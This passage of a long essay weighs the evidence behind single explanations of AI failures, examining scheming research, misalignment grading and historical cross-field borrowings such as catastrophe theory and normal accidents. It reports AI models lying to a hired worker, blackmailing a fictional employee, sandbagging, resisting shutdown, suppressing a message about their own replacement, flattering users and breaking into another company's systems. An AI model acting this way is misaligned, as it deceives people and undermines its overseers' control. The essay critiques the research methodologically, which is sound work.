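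*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) is the broadest of these studies. It took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts test each claim. Of the 504 reanalyses by 457 analysts, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses with comparable figures came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst who tested the claim reached the original conclusion. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data, and analysts who gave their own expertise a high rating were no more likely to agree with the original results.

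These figures could be too high or too low. Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose results they couldn't reproduce by following the published method, which makes the literature look more robust than it is. But some analysts may have wanted to find something different, which would make it look less robust. Even a modest rate of disagreement matters for a framing that depends on several findings at once. If each of five findings has a 74 percent chance of surviving another analyst's choices, all five survive only about 22 percent of the time.

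Analysts sometimes disagree because they are answering different questions. In one project, many teams used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* reports that sociologists who re-examined the project found four interpretations of the question and blamed the varied results on the question's lack of clarity. The question of whether a set of AI failures shares a mechanism is at least as open to interpretation.

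It is less clear whether analysts favour the answers they want. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) examined 71 teams that had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support than teams that opposed it, and five modelling choices accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. But *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* reports that a coding error had excluded four teams whose results contradicted this pattern. When those teams were included, the pattern was no longer statistically significant. The experiment is still good evidence that analysts' choices affect their results, but it offers little support for the claim that ideology drives those choices.

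Results in AI research can also depend on how answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had language models grade a fixed set of model answers from emergent misalignment experiments, using different grading settings. The share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on which model did the grading and how borderline scores were treated. If a summary contrasts 4 percent in one paper with 12 percent in another, the difference may therefore come from the grading rather than the models being tested.

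### Scheming and ape language

Loose measurement is also a theme of the best-known criticism of research on AI scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as evidence that she could combine words creatively. Herb Terrace began his own project as an enthusiast, but he recorded and counted every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's longest quoted utterance was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. Terrace's results, published in 1979, led funders to withdraw. The anecdotes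 had been accurate, but nobody had worked out how often an ape that signs all day would produce a good combination by chance.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in work on scheming. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to get past a test that blocks bots, and lied to the worker about being blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. People who cited the muscle research similarly left out details that weakened its story. Some researchers did include caveats, for example by calling a result an existence proof based on one example, but later authors can cite the result without them.

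Controls and theory are often weak too. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. In other experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and allowing people to shut it down, and treat any wavering as resistance. The paper points out that a model might waver in the same way between recommending two desserts, which nobody would call an existential risk. Without a theory of how scheming differs from confusion or obedience, the results can't distinguish them. The paper also objects to describing models as "pretending" or "willing" when the evidence doesn't require it.

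The criticism has weaknesses. It relies on chosen examples, and although Summerfield and colleagues say that not every fault applies to every paper, they don't count how many papers have each one. The comparison with apes is mainly an illustration. Researchers can save an AI experiment's prompts and rerun them thousands of times, so hidden cues are much easier to find than they were with Nim. AI systems, unlike apes, also become more capable every few months, as Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge.

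Defenders of scheming research accept much of this but argue that the need for controls depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know how often models scheme must have controls, because instructions can make a model do almost anything. One example may be enough to show that a model is capable of elaborate deception, if the deception is too complicated to be an accident. And a single counterexample, however contrived, refutes the claim that a model always behaves well. A much-criticised experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional employee was meant to provide such a counterexample. This argument is a good defence of the experiment, but it does not justify a summary that treats the blackmail as evidence of what models usually do.

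They also defend words like "deceive". Strategic deception means trying to make someone believe what you don't believe yourself, so it is hard to define without mentioning beliefs. Summerfield and colleagues answer that a model is like an actor, whose crimes on stage reveal little about the person. But users mostly interact with one character, the model's usual assistant, and that character's habits matter whatever produces them. An experimenter then has to show that this character misbehaved, rather than another one that the scenario prompted.

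Another objection is that waiting for strong evidence could be disastrous. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They reply that weak evidence can justify monitoring and incident reporting, as long as nobody describes it as strong.

### How far newer evidence answers the criticism

The most direct response came from the same institute. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) registered their study in advance and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 artificial workplaces. In one workplace, an assistant that picked out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system pursuing its own ends.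 These included a threat of replacement and human review of the system's actions. The other six included general instructions, irrelevant text and the date.

The first versions of Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios produced almost no misbehaviour, so they had to change the scenarios to get some. This can create false results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of runs whatever the circumstances. Researchers write 40 versions of a scenario containing a threat, run each 20 times, and keep the one with the most misbehaviour. By luck alone, that version will usually show a rate of 15 or 20 percent. If they then remove the threat and repeat the runs, the rate will fall back towards 5 percent, and the threat will seem to have caused the difference. To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

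Strategic and non-strategic features explained the misbehaviour about equally well, and the strategic ones didn't become more important in more capable models. More capable models did seem more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's, though individual models varied a lot. The study meets the demand for controls and statistics, but it does less to provide a theory, because its authors call their division into strategic and non-strategic features a judgement call. The finding of roughly equal influence also depends on which features were listed. One list includes the date and the names of formatting tags, and replacing those with more influential features could change the result.

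Other work supports simpler explanations for some results. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and about 5 percent of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Some of the effects that researchers attribute to harmful training data may therefore come from any unusual training. Gupta and colleagues also tested detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and these often reacted to sarcasm or to lines the model was reciting. A separate investigation traced much of the reported resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish a task.

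Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a model does, of the harm that follows, and of why the model behaves that way. Collecting more studies of one kind doesn't provide evidence of another. Fifty reports that models flatter, cheat and mislead are strong evidence about behaviour, but the claim that these failures share one mechanism is about causes, and supporting it requires interventions.

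None of these experiments shows how often models scheme in ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) says that laboratory scenarios are often unrealistic and may reveal capability rather than inclination, and instead searches public sources for real incidents. OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, so the main open questions now are how often agents take serious unsanctioned actions outside fictional scenarios, and why.

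### Summaries written with language models

Language models now help write many summaries and can introduce errors of their own. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for changes that widened a claim, such as turning "the treatment helped these patients" into "the treatment helps patients". Even when prompted to be accurate, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain broad generalisations, and newer models tended to do worse. These models are now old, so current rates may differ.

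Small changes of this kind can remove the details that count against a framing. For example, the summary "consistency training increases sycophancy" omits the difference that Africa and Mani found between base and instruction-tuned models, which is a clue that the mechanism may not be general.

A chatbot can also encourage someone to believe a theory that it helped to write. On the forum LessWrong, the 2025 post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* addressed people who had developed ambitious theories in long conversations with chatbots. Such accounts are anecdotes and don't show how common the problem is, but a chatbot's praise is weak evidence if it praises bad theories almost as often as good ones. If it praises 95 percent of good theories and 90 percent of bad ones, its praise multiplies the odds that a theory is good by only 1.06. Asking several chatbots helps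 less than it seems to, because they make many of the same errors.

### Remedies

The standard protection against a selective search is to decide in advance where to look, which terms to use and which studies to include. Gøtzsche reports that of 38 ordinary reviews recommending physical measures against house dust mites for asthma, 27 cited trials that were more favourable than the available trials as a whole, and only one cited trials that were less favourable. The trial they cited most often had seven patients in each group. His group's systematic review, which eventually covered 55 randomised trials, found that such measures didn't help patients. Gøtzsche is a party to that dispute, but anyone can check his list of trials against his rules for including them.

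A search that follows written rules can still miss studies. Gøtzsche complains that Duyx and colleagues missed his 1987 study of citation bias, although its title contained one of their search terms and three of the papers they included had cited it. He could show this because they had published their search plan. An author who picks examples of AI failures without such a plan gives critics no similar way to check for omissions.

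Listing the failures that the framing does not fit guards against forgetting, which seems to have been Bishop's problem. If the framing is diffusion of responsibility, the list would include Srinivasan and colleagues' news-recommendation task, where the evidence for that mechanism was weak. The author should define what counts as a misfit before collecting cases, because otherwise it is easy to leave out the ones that count against the framing.

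Having people who don't know the hypothesis do the coding can help keep categories from being stretched to fit it. The best evidence for this is indirect. Mahoney's referees rated identical methods differently depending on the results. Suppose coders read 100 descriptions of AI training, 50 from models that later failed and 50 from models that behaved well, without knowing which are which. They mark every case in which the reward left out something important. If they mark 45 of the failures and 40 of the successes, flawed rewards are common in both groups and do little to explain why some models fail. If they mark 45 of the failures and only 10 of the successes, the framing has identified a real difference, though it would still take an experiment to show that flawed rewards caused the failures.

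## Historical cases of explanations that spread across sciences

People who argue from history also choose their examples selectively. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) describes how the science writer John Horgan attacked chaos theory and complexity theory in the 1990s by grouping them with catastrophe theory, which many scientists already regarded as a fad. A supporter of chaos theory or complexity theory could have compared it with the physics of magnets, which helped found the modern study of neural networks. Anyone who promotes or attacks a framing for AI failures can choose examples in the same way. The four cases below show some ways borrowing can go well or badly, but not how often it goes well.

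### Magnets and memory

In a spin glass, an alloy such as copper with a little iron, each magnetic atom pushes some of the others to point the same way and some to point the opposite way. No arrangement satisfies every push, so the alloy can settle into many stable arrangements. In *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities*, Hopfield (1982) applied similar mathematics to a network of simplified neurons. Each neuron is either on or off, and the stable arrangements are the network's memories.

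To store a pattern, the network strengthens the connection between any two neurons that are in the same state in that pattern and weakens it between any two that differ. To recall the pattern, it starts from a damaged copy. The neurons then update one at a time, each switching on if its total input is positive and off if it is negative. If sᵢ is the state of neuron i (+1 for on, −1 for off) and wᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection with neuron j, the network has an energy

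- E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where the sum covers every pair of different neurons, counted in both directions. As long as each connection is equally strong both ways, no update can raise this energy, so the network has to come to rest somewhere. If the damaged copy is close enough to the original, it comes to rest at or very near the complete pattern.

The physics also predicts how many patterns such a network can store. Suppose N neurons store P random patterns and the network is currently showing one of them. That pattern pushes each neuron towards its correct state with a strength of 1, while the other patterns add random interference with a standard deviation of about √(P/N). With 1,000 neurons and 100 patterns, the interference flips each neuron about 0.08 percent of the time, or less than one neuron on average. With 200 patterns, about 13 neurons flip at the first step, and these errors cause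 others.

Hopfield's simulations suggested that recall breaks down at about 0.15 patterns per neuron. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used physicists' methods for spin glasses to calculate the limit, and got about 0.138. Simulations could have shown this number to be wrong, but they roughly agreed with it.

The theory was less well supported as an account of brains. Real neurons don't have only two states, and their connections are rarely equal in both directions. Hopfield reported that the network's abilities depended only weakly on the details of the model. *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (Hopfield, 1984) extended the result to neurons whose output varies smoothly. This answered the objection about two states, but a simulation can confirm that a network of this kind stores 138 patterns per 1,000 neurons without showing that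 any animal stores memories this way.

The clearest lasting result of borrowing from statistical physics was a set of tools for building and analysing artificial networks. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski used it to design the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns. John Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that enabled machine learning with neural networks. The prize is good evidence that the borrowing was useful, but it isn't evidence that the brain or today's language models work like spin glasses.

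### Information theory outside engineering

Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, published in 1948, set out to solve an engineering problem, which was how to reproduce at one place a message selected at another. He measured information in bits, by how much uncertainty a message removes, and proved that every noisy channel has a capacity. If a channel flips a fraction p of the bits at random, then for each bit sent

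- capacity = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If a channel flips 11 percent of the bits, its capacity is half a bit per bit sent, so engineers who want errors to be as rare as they like must send at least two bits for every bit of the message. They can measure the fraction of bits flipped and see how close their codes come to the limit, and in the 1990s they found codes that came very close. The engineer John Pierce, a colleague of Shannon's, thought the theory clarified the communication engineer's problem about as much as anyone could. But in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, Pierce (1973) also judged most of the papers published on the subject through 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work.

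Psychologists borrowed the idea of a capacity measured in bits and applied it to short-term memory. If memory holds a fixed number of bits, people should recall far fewer items when each item carries more information. George Miller reviewed the evidence in 1956 and found that people could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry nine bits. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about ten bits, so a nine-bit memory couldn't hold even one, yet people could repeat about five. Miller concluded that the limit was on the number of familiar chunks, not bits. The borrowed idea was wrong about this kind of memory, but it was precise enough for psychologists to test and learn from.

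Other borrowings lasted. In 1954 Paul Fitts used an analogy with channel capacity, from information theory, to predict how long people take to move a hand to a target. In his formula, the time grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the target's distance to its width. Designers of computer interfaces still use the formula, and they can do so without accepting the analogy.

Many applications had no such numbers. *TMI*, a chapter of a biography of Shannon, describes how his information theory became fashionable. In 1953 Fortune magazine compared it to relativity and quantum theory, although Shannon had read a draft and asked for something more modest. Researchers proposed using the theory to study birdsong, and mentioning it often helped them get funding. Robert Fano, who worked on the theory, disliked its name because it is about transmitting information, not information in general.

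In 1955 the chairman of the engineers' professional group on information theory asked whether the group should expand into management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon replied in 1956 with a one-page editorial called "The Bandwagon". He expected many of his concepts to prove useful in other fields and thought some results were already promising. But he warned that establishing an application required slow work with hypotheses and experiments, and was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". Elias (1958), in *Two Famous Papers*, made fun of such translation by describing a paper that many authors kept writing under different titles. He called it "Information Theory, Photosynthesis and Religion", and said it discusses the surprisingly close relationship between the vocabulary of information theory and that of some other subject.

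Miller and the paper Elias mocked both used vocabulary from Shannon's theory, but Miller also calculated how many words people should be able to remember and compared the answer with how many they actually remembered.

### Catastrophe theory

The French mathematician René Thom studied how systems that change smoothly can suddenly jump. Suppose a system always settles where some quantity, such as energy, is at a minimum, and no more than four factors control it. Thom showed that its jumps can then take only seven basic forms, which he called elementary catastrophes. Most applications used the cusp, which has two controlling factors, a and b. The system's state x settles at a minimum of

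- V = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

so that x³ − bx − a = 0. Suppose b is 3 and a rises slowly from −3. The state creeps upwards until a reaches 2, when it jumps from −1 to 2. If a then falls again, the state doesn't jump back until a reaches −2. If b is negative, there are no jumps at all.

The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied catastrophe theory to behaviour. His 1976 Scientific American article, *Catastrophe Theory*, begins with a dog that is both angry and afraid. In the cusp model the dog either attacks or flees, whereas a simple model might predict that the two emotions cancel out and leave it indifferent. The cusp model also predicts that an attacking dog will suddenly run away if you keep frightening it. An observer can judge the dog's rage by how far its mouth is open and its fear by how flat its ears are. Zeeman offered similar models of arguments, self-pity, war, stock market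 crashes and anorexia.

A few of these catastrophe theory models made testable predictions. For tropical fish that defend nests on coral reefs, the cusp model predicts that a fish chasing an intruder will give up farther from its nest than the point at which a fleeing fish will turn to fight. A diver could measure both distances. Zeeman also noted that in mating pairs, the fish nearer the nest defends it harder. That observation fits the model, but it would also fit almost any theory in which animals protect their nests.

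Some of the other models are harder to prove wrong. In the war model, threat and cost determine a nation's policy, which ranges from surrender to attack. The model fits a threatened nation that makes concessions and then suddenly declares war. It can also fit one that keeps making concessions, because the threat may not yet have reached the edge of the cusp, and nobody can say where that edge is without a way to measure threat and cost. In the stock market model, one factor was the demand for shares. Zeeman found the other harder to identify, but suggested that it might be related to how much of the market speculators hold.

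Zeeman acknowledged part of this problem, writing that his models of dogs, fish and people described behaviour but could not yet explain it. He contrasted them with a toy he had built from a cardboard disc and rubber bands, which jumps in the same way. The cause of the toy's jumps is clear, because the disc turns to wherever the tension in the bands is lowest. For the dog, Zeeman could only suggest that stable states of the brain play the same part. Yet the same article claims that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, a catastrophe must describe the process. That goes beyond Thom's theorem, which applies only if the system minimises or maximises something.

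Zeeman tried to test catastrophe theory with data on disturbances at Gartree prison in England in 1972. According to Rosser, the two factors were alienation, measured by punishments plus segregation, and tension, measured by sickness plus requests to see the governor plus welfare visits. Critics called these variables arbitrary and the statistics improper. Rosser has published catastrophe models himself and thinks the theory deserves a better reputation, but agrees with most of the criticism of this study.

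The choice of variables matters because it gives a researcher freedom to fit the theory. Suppose a researcher has ten kinds of prison record, and adds two together to measure alienation and three of the others to measure tension. There are 2,520 ways to choose them, and some are likely to produce data that resemble a cusp by chance. To rule that out, the researcher could fix the definitions using one prison's records and then test them on another's.

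Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann published the best-known attack on catastrophe theory in 1977. They argued that most of its applications were either qualitative and useless or quantitative and badly done, though they accepted some in physics and engineering, where researchers could derive the equations from physical laws. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) examined a war model by Zeeman and Carlos Isnard and concluded that its catastrophes were "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". A researcher who already knows that wars begin suddenly learns nothing from a model with a sudden jump unless it also indicates when the jump will come.

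Critics also pointed out that the mathematics requires a quantity for the system to minimise, and that many applications wrongly treated time as a controlling factor. Rosser considers the need for a minimised quantity a serious problem for economics, but notes that some models of regional trade and of general equilibrium have one. Critics also complained that the seven forms cover only a few of the ways systems can jump. That is true, but it counts only against people who thought the theory explained every sudden change.

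Defenders of catastrophe theory replied that its critics were rejecting good applications along with bad ones. Sussmann and Zahler had argued that because a surface can be fitted to any set of points, local data can never confirm its overall shape. Rosser answers that this argument would rule out statistical tests of any curved relationship. Some economists did use proper methods. Edwin Fischer and Werner Jammernegg fitted a cusp to American data from 1957 to 1983, and placed its tip at about 7 percent unemployment and 7 percent expected inflation. Data could show this model to be wrong, because it implies that the economy will jump under some conditions and change smoothly under others.

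The critics also made a mistake about the stock market. In Zeeman's model, some traders buy shares because they are cheap, and others buy because the price is rising. Zahler and Sussmann called this unscientific because the second group doesn't have rational expectations. Many financial economists would have agreed at the time, but in October 1987 the American market fell 22 percent in a day, and models with trend-following traders later became common. Rosser sees this as a vindication of Zeeman, though it supports Zeeman's assumption about traders more than the borrowed mathematics, since few of the later models use catastrophe theory.

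Thom eventually accepted the main criticism of the models' practical value and gave up the stronger claims. He still defended catastrophe theory as a way of understanding reality and classifying similar situations, which is closer to an illustration. The mathematics was never in doubt and still applies to buckling beams and to the bright curves that light makes in a coffee cup. A 2003 model of pollution in lakes used one of Thom's results without mentioning catastrophe theory.

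### Scale-free networks

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that in three very different networks, a few nodes had very many links and most had very few. The fraction of nodes with k links followed a power law, k^−α. If α is 2.5, nodes with 20 links are about 5.7 times rarer than nodes with 10, and nodes with 2,000 links are about 5.7 times rarer than nodes with 1,000. Because this ratio is the same at every scale, physicists call these networks scale-free.

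Barabási and Albert explained the pattern by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. They also borrowed the idea of universality from the physics of complex systems. It holds that systems made of different parts can behave alike because most details don't matter. Holme (2019) recalls in *Rare and everywhere* that within a few years many papers reported new scale-free networks and new mechanisms to produce them.

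In an infinitely large network with α below 3, an epidemic can always reach a large fraction of the population, however weakly infectious the disease is. If human contacts followed this pattern, slightly reducing the infection rate might never be enough to stop an outbreak.

Researchers at first tested for a power law by plotting the data on logarithmic axes and checking whether the points formed a straight line. Holme calls this method inexact and prone to bias. Other curves can look straight over the range that real data cover, especially the log-normal, which arises when many random factors multiply. James Jones and Mark Handcock used statistical tests to challenge some of the power-law claims in 2003, and in 2009 Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published a general procedure for testing such claims.

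Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, then applied such methods to 928 networks from a large online index. For each network, they found the part of the data that best fitted a power law, tested whether a power law was plausible there, and compared the power law with four other curves. They used several definitions of "scale-free" because researchers disagreed about what it meant. A network with several kinds of link can yield several graphs, so each definition also states how many of those graphs must qualify.

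| Strength of evidence | Main requirement | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Super-weak | None of the other curves fits better, in at least half of the graphs | 46% |
| Weakest | A power law is plausible, in at least half | 29% |
| Weak | As above, and the power law covers at least 50 nodes | 19% |
| Strong | Meets both the weak and super-weak requirements, with α between 2 and 3 | 10% |
| Strongest | Meets the strong requirements in at least 90% of the graphs, and the super-weak ones in at least 95% | 4% |
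| None | Fails both the super-weak and weakest requirements | 49% |

The log-normal fitted better than the power law in 48 percent of networks and worse in only 12 percent. No social network reached the strong category, but 28 percent of technological ones did.

Some network scientists thought this test was too strict, and the criticism has some merit, at least for the top category. When Broido and Clauset required only one graph per network to qualify, the share of networks with the strongest evidence rose from 4 to 18 percent. Under this looser rule, artificial directed networks grown by preferential attachment reached the top category, as they should, which suggests that the stricter rule could exclude the kind of networks the theory describes. But strictness doesn't explain the results in the weaker categories. The plausibility test wrongly rejects a true power law only a tenth of the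 time, so if every network followed one exactly, about 90 percent or more should have passed, but only 29 percent did.

A deeper objection is that the definition applies only to infinitely large networks. Holme explains that, on this view, a network is scale-free if its connections would approach a power law as it kept growing in the same way. A network could therefore fail a statistical test today and pass it later. To check whether a network is scale-free in this sense, researchers would have to work out how it grows and then extrapolate to infinity, which is impossible if nobody recorded its growth. Until they do, no measurement of the network as it is can refute the claim. Holme suggests keeping both meanings and distinguishing between them.

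The measured exponents are less certain than they seem. Tiandong Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted 3,440 datasets from Broido and Clauset's networks. Two fitting methods disagreed in 10.6 percent of cases about whether the exponent α was above or below 3, the threshold that matters for epidemics. In one network of physics coauthors, restricting where the power law could begin roughly halved the estimated exponent. These discrepancies make individual networks harder to classify, but they don't restore the claim that nearly all networks are scale-free.

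A narrower claim survived, that many networks have a few nodes with far more links than the rest. This often matters more than whether the networks follow an exact power law. Strong evidence also supports preferential attachment in some networks, such as citations between scientific papers. But different processes can produce a power law, so even if all 928 networks had passed, researchers would still have needed to watch them grow to find out why they followed one.

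### What people could have seen at the time

These outcomes are easy to explain now, so it is more useful to compare what a careful reader could have noticed before they were clear.

| Borrowed explanation | What researchers measured in the new field | Early comparison with rivals | Early admission of limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin glasses and neural networks | Patterns stored per artificial neuron | Simulations checked the theory of the model, not rival theories of the brain | Recall fails above a certain load |
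| Information theory and human memory | Items recalled and bits per item | A limit in bits against a limit in chunks | Shannon's and Miller's papers of 1956 |
| Catastrophe theory and behaviour | Facial expressions in dogs and sums of prison records, but no clear measure of threat | A model in which rage and fear cancel out | Zeeman's statement that the models did not yet explain behaviour |
| Scale-free networks | Links per node | Few rigorous comparisons with other curves | Mostly from critics |

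Measurement helps. The two best predictions in these cases, the storage limit and the number of words people can repeat, both concerned quantities that anyone could count in the new field. But Barabási and Albert's followers also counted something real, and many still reached wrong conclusions because they didn't compare their power-law curve with a serious alternative. They could have compared it with a log-normal using the data they already had.

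The rival model also has to be plausible. Zeeman compared the cusp with another model of the dog, but that model predicted that a furious and terrified animal would be indifferent, which few people would expect. A better rival would have been a model in which the dog follows whichever emotion is stronger. This model also predicts sudden switches, but the dog switches back at the same point, whereas in the cusp model it switches back later. An experimenter could have tested that difference.

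Admitting limits seems to have helped only when it changed what researchers did next. Miller switched from measuring memory span in bits to counting chunks. Zeeman conceded that his models weren't yet explanations, but still applied them to war and anorexia in the same article. Among AI framings, Ozer and Nti's use of criminology looks better than most in this respect, because they reported that their first predictions had failed. Wang and Huang's economic theory has equations as precise as those in the spin-glass case, but it has no equivalent of the storage limit until someone measures λ in a real model.

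### Why these cases can't give a success rate

Counting past successes and failures is an unreliable way to judge the next borrowed explanation, because the number of successes ranges from one to four depending on which application of each explanation is counted. Spin-glass physics succeeded in machine learning, but its success as a theory of the brain is much less clear. Information theory failed to explain the limit on short-term memory but succeeded with hand movements.

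The larger problem is that the famous cases may not be representative. Suppose scientists have borrowed 1,000 explanations and 50 of them worked, a success rate of 5 percent. If historians write about 20 of the successes and 10 of the failures, their readers will see a success rate of 67 percent. If historians prefer spectacular failures and write about five successes and 20 failures, readers will see a rate of 20 percent. Most failed borrowings probably end as a few papers that nobody cites, so they are especially easy to miss. Single comparisons have the same weakness. For example, research on AI scheming has been compared to the attempts to teach apes language, which people remember partly because they ended so badly.

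Even four cases drawn at random would be weak evidence of how often such borrowings succeed. Two successes out of four are compatible with any true success rate from about 7 to 93 percent. The lessons in the table above are also less secure than they look. If two borrowings succeeded and two failed, and you assigned each one ten yes-or-no features by coin toss, there would be a 74 percent chance that at least one feature perfectly separated the successes from the failures. Measurement and comparison with rival explanations are good practice for other reasons, and these four cases add only a little support.

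To sample cases fairly, a researcher would select them without regard to how they turned out. She might list every paper from certain journals and years that applies a model from one science to another, then draw 200 at random. She would decide in advance what counts as borrowing, how long to wait before judging the result, and what counts as success. Improving predictions, identifying a mechanism and attracting citations are different achievements, so she should score them separately. One group of coders would read only the early papers and record what the authors measured and which rival explanations they considered. Another group, who hadn't seen those records, would judge which borrowed models survived.

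She would also need to avoid counting related cases as independent, such as 30 papers that all applied the cusp to behaviour. Broido and Clauset faced a similar problem. Their index gave them a far better sample than the three networks that started the debate, but 28 percent of the sample were fungal or slime mould networks, none of which were scale-free. Excluding these raised the share of networks with at least super-weak evidence of scale-free structure from 46 to 65 percent, but the share with the strongest evidence rose only from 4 to 5 percent.

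If 20 of 100 independent borrowings succeeded, the true success rate would probably lie between 13 and 29 percent. That range would be a better starting point than the auditor's guess that a framing had a 10 percent chance of being true, provided that AI framings are similar to the borrowings in the sample. AI framings might succeed less often, since researchers can propose them quickly and the systems they describe change every few months. But researchers can also rerun an AI model as often as they like, unlike an event such as a prison riot, so AI framings might instead succeed more often.

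## Accident reports and the theory of normal accidents

The closest precedent for a single explanation of AI failures comes from research on industrial accidents. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that disasters in nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft happen because these systems are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. He thought any such system would eventually have an accident that no single broken part explains.

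A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if it has so little slack that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents system accidents, or normal accidents. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, explains that "normal" means inevitable rather than frequent, and that an accident counts as normal only if the designers had not anticipated how the failures would interact.

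### From one reactor to a general theory

Perrow developed the theory from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Moisture got into the air lines that controlled some valves, and the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves in their pipes closed after maintenance, and a repair tag hid one of the warning lights. Pressure in the reactor rose until a relief valve opened. The valve then stuck open, but it appeared shut in the control room because the indicator light showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

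All of this happened within about 13 seconds. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. The operators cut back the emergency supply because a gauge suggested that the reactor had too much water. Perrow argued that they could not have understood the situation from the readings they had.

Each fault was minor, and the plant had a backup for most of them. But a plant with 1,000 parts has about 41 billion sets of four parts that could fail together, so designers can't check them all. Adding safety devices can make this worse, because each device is another part that could fail in combination with the others.

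Perrow then placed other industries and organisations on the same two axes:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, mines |

He acknowledged that these placements were his own judgements and that nobody had a reliable way to measure either property. A system's placement could also change. He thought better organisation and technology had made air traffic control both less complex and less tightly coupled.

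Perrow believed that complex, tightly coupled systems face a dilemma. Tight coupling requires central control, so that everyone responds quickly in the same way, but complexity requires that the people on the spot be free to work out what is happening. He thought no organisation could do both well, and recommended abandoning nuclear power.

### Organisations that seemed to escape

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that ran dangerous, complicated systems with very few serious accidents. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists features these high-reliability organisations share, including constant training, redundancy and a strong culture of vigilance. Their leaders set goals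 centrally but let people make decisions locally, which is how they are supposed to escape Perrow's dilemma.

An organisation that rarely has accidents can still have one eventually, so a good record doesn't refute Perrow. A system with a 1 percent chance of disaster each year has a 63 percent chance of at least one in a century, and is almost certain to have one in a thousand years. But this is true of systems anywhere in Perrow's table, so his theory is informative only if complex, tightly coupled systems have these accidents more often than other systems do.

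The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the safety record of US nuclear weapons. This was a hard case for Perrow, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and there had been no accidental nuclear explosion or war. Both theories were consistent with that record, so Sagan looked for evidence on points where they differed, such as close calls, the effects of redundancy, and whether organisations learned from their mistakes.

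He found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm there ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive towards the runway to stop them. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near an early-warning radar station in Greenland. It was there partly to check that the station still existed if communications failed, so a safety measure had created a new way to mistake an accident for an attack.

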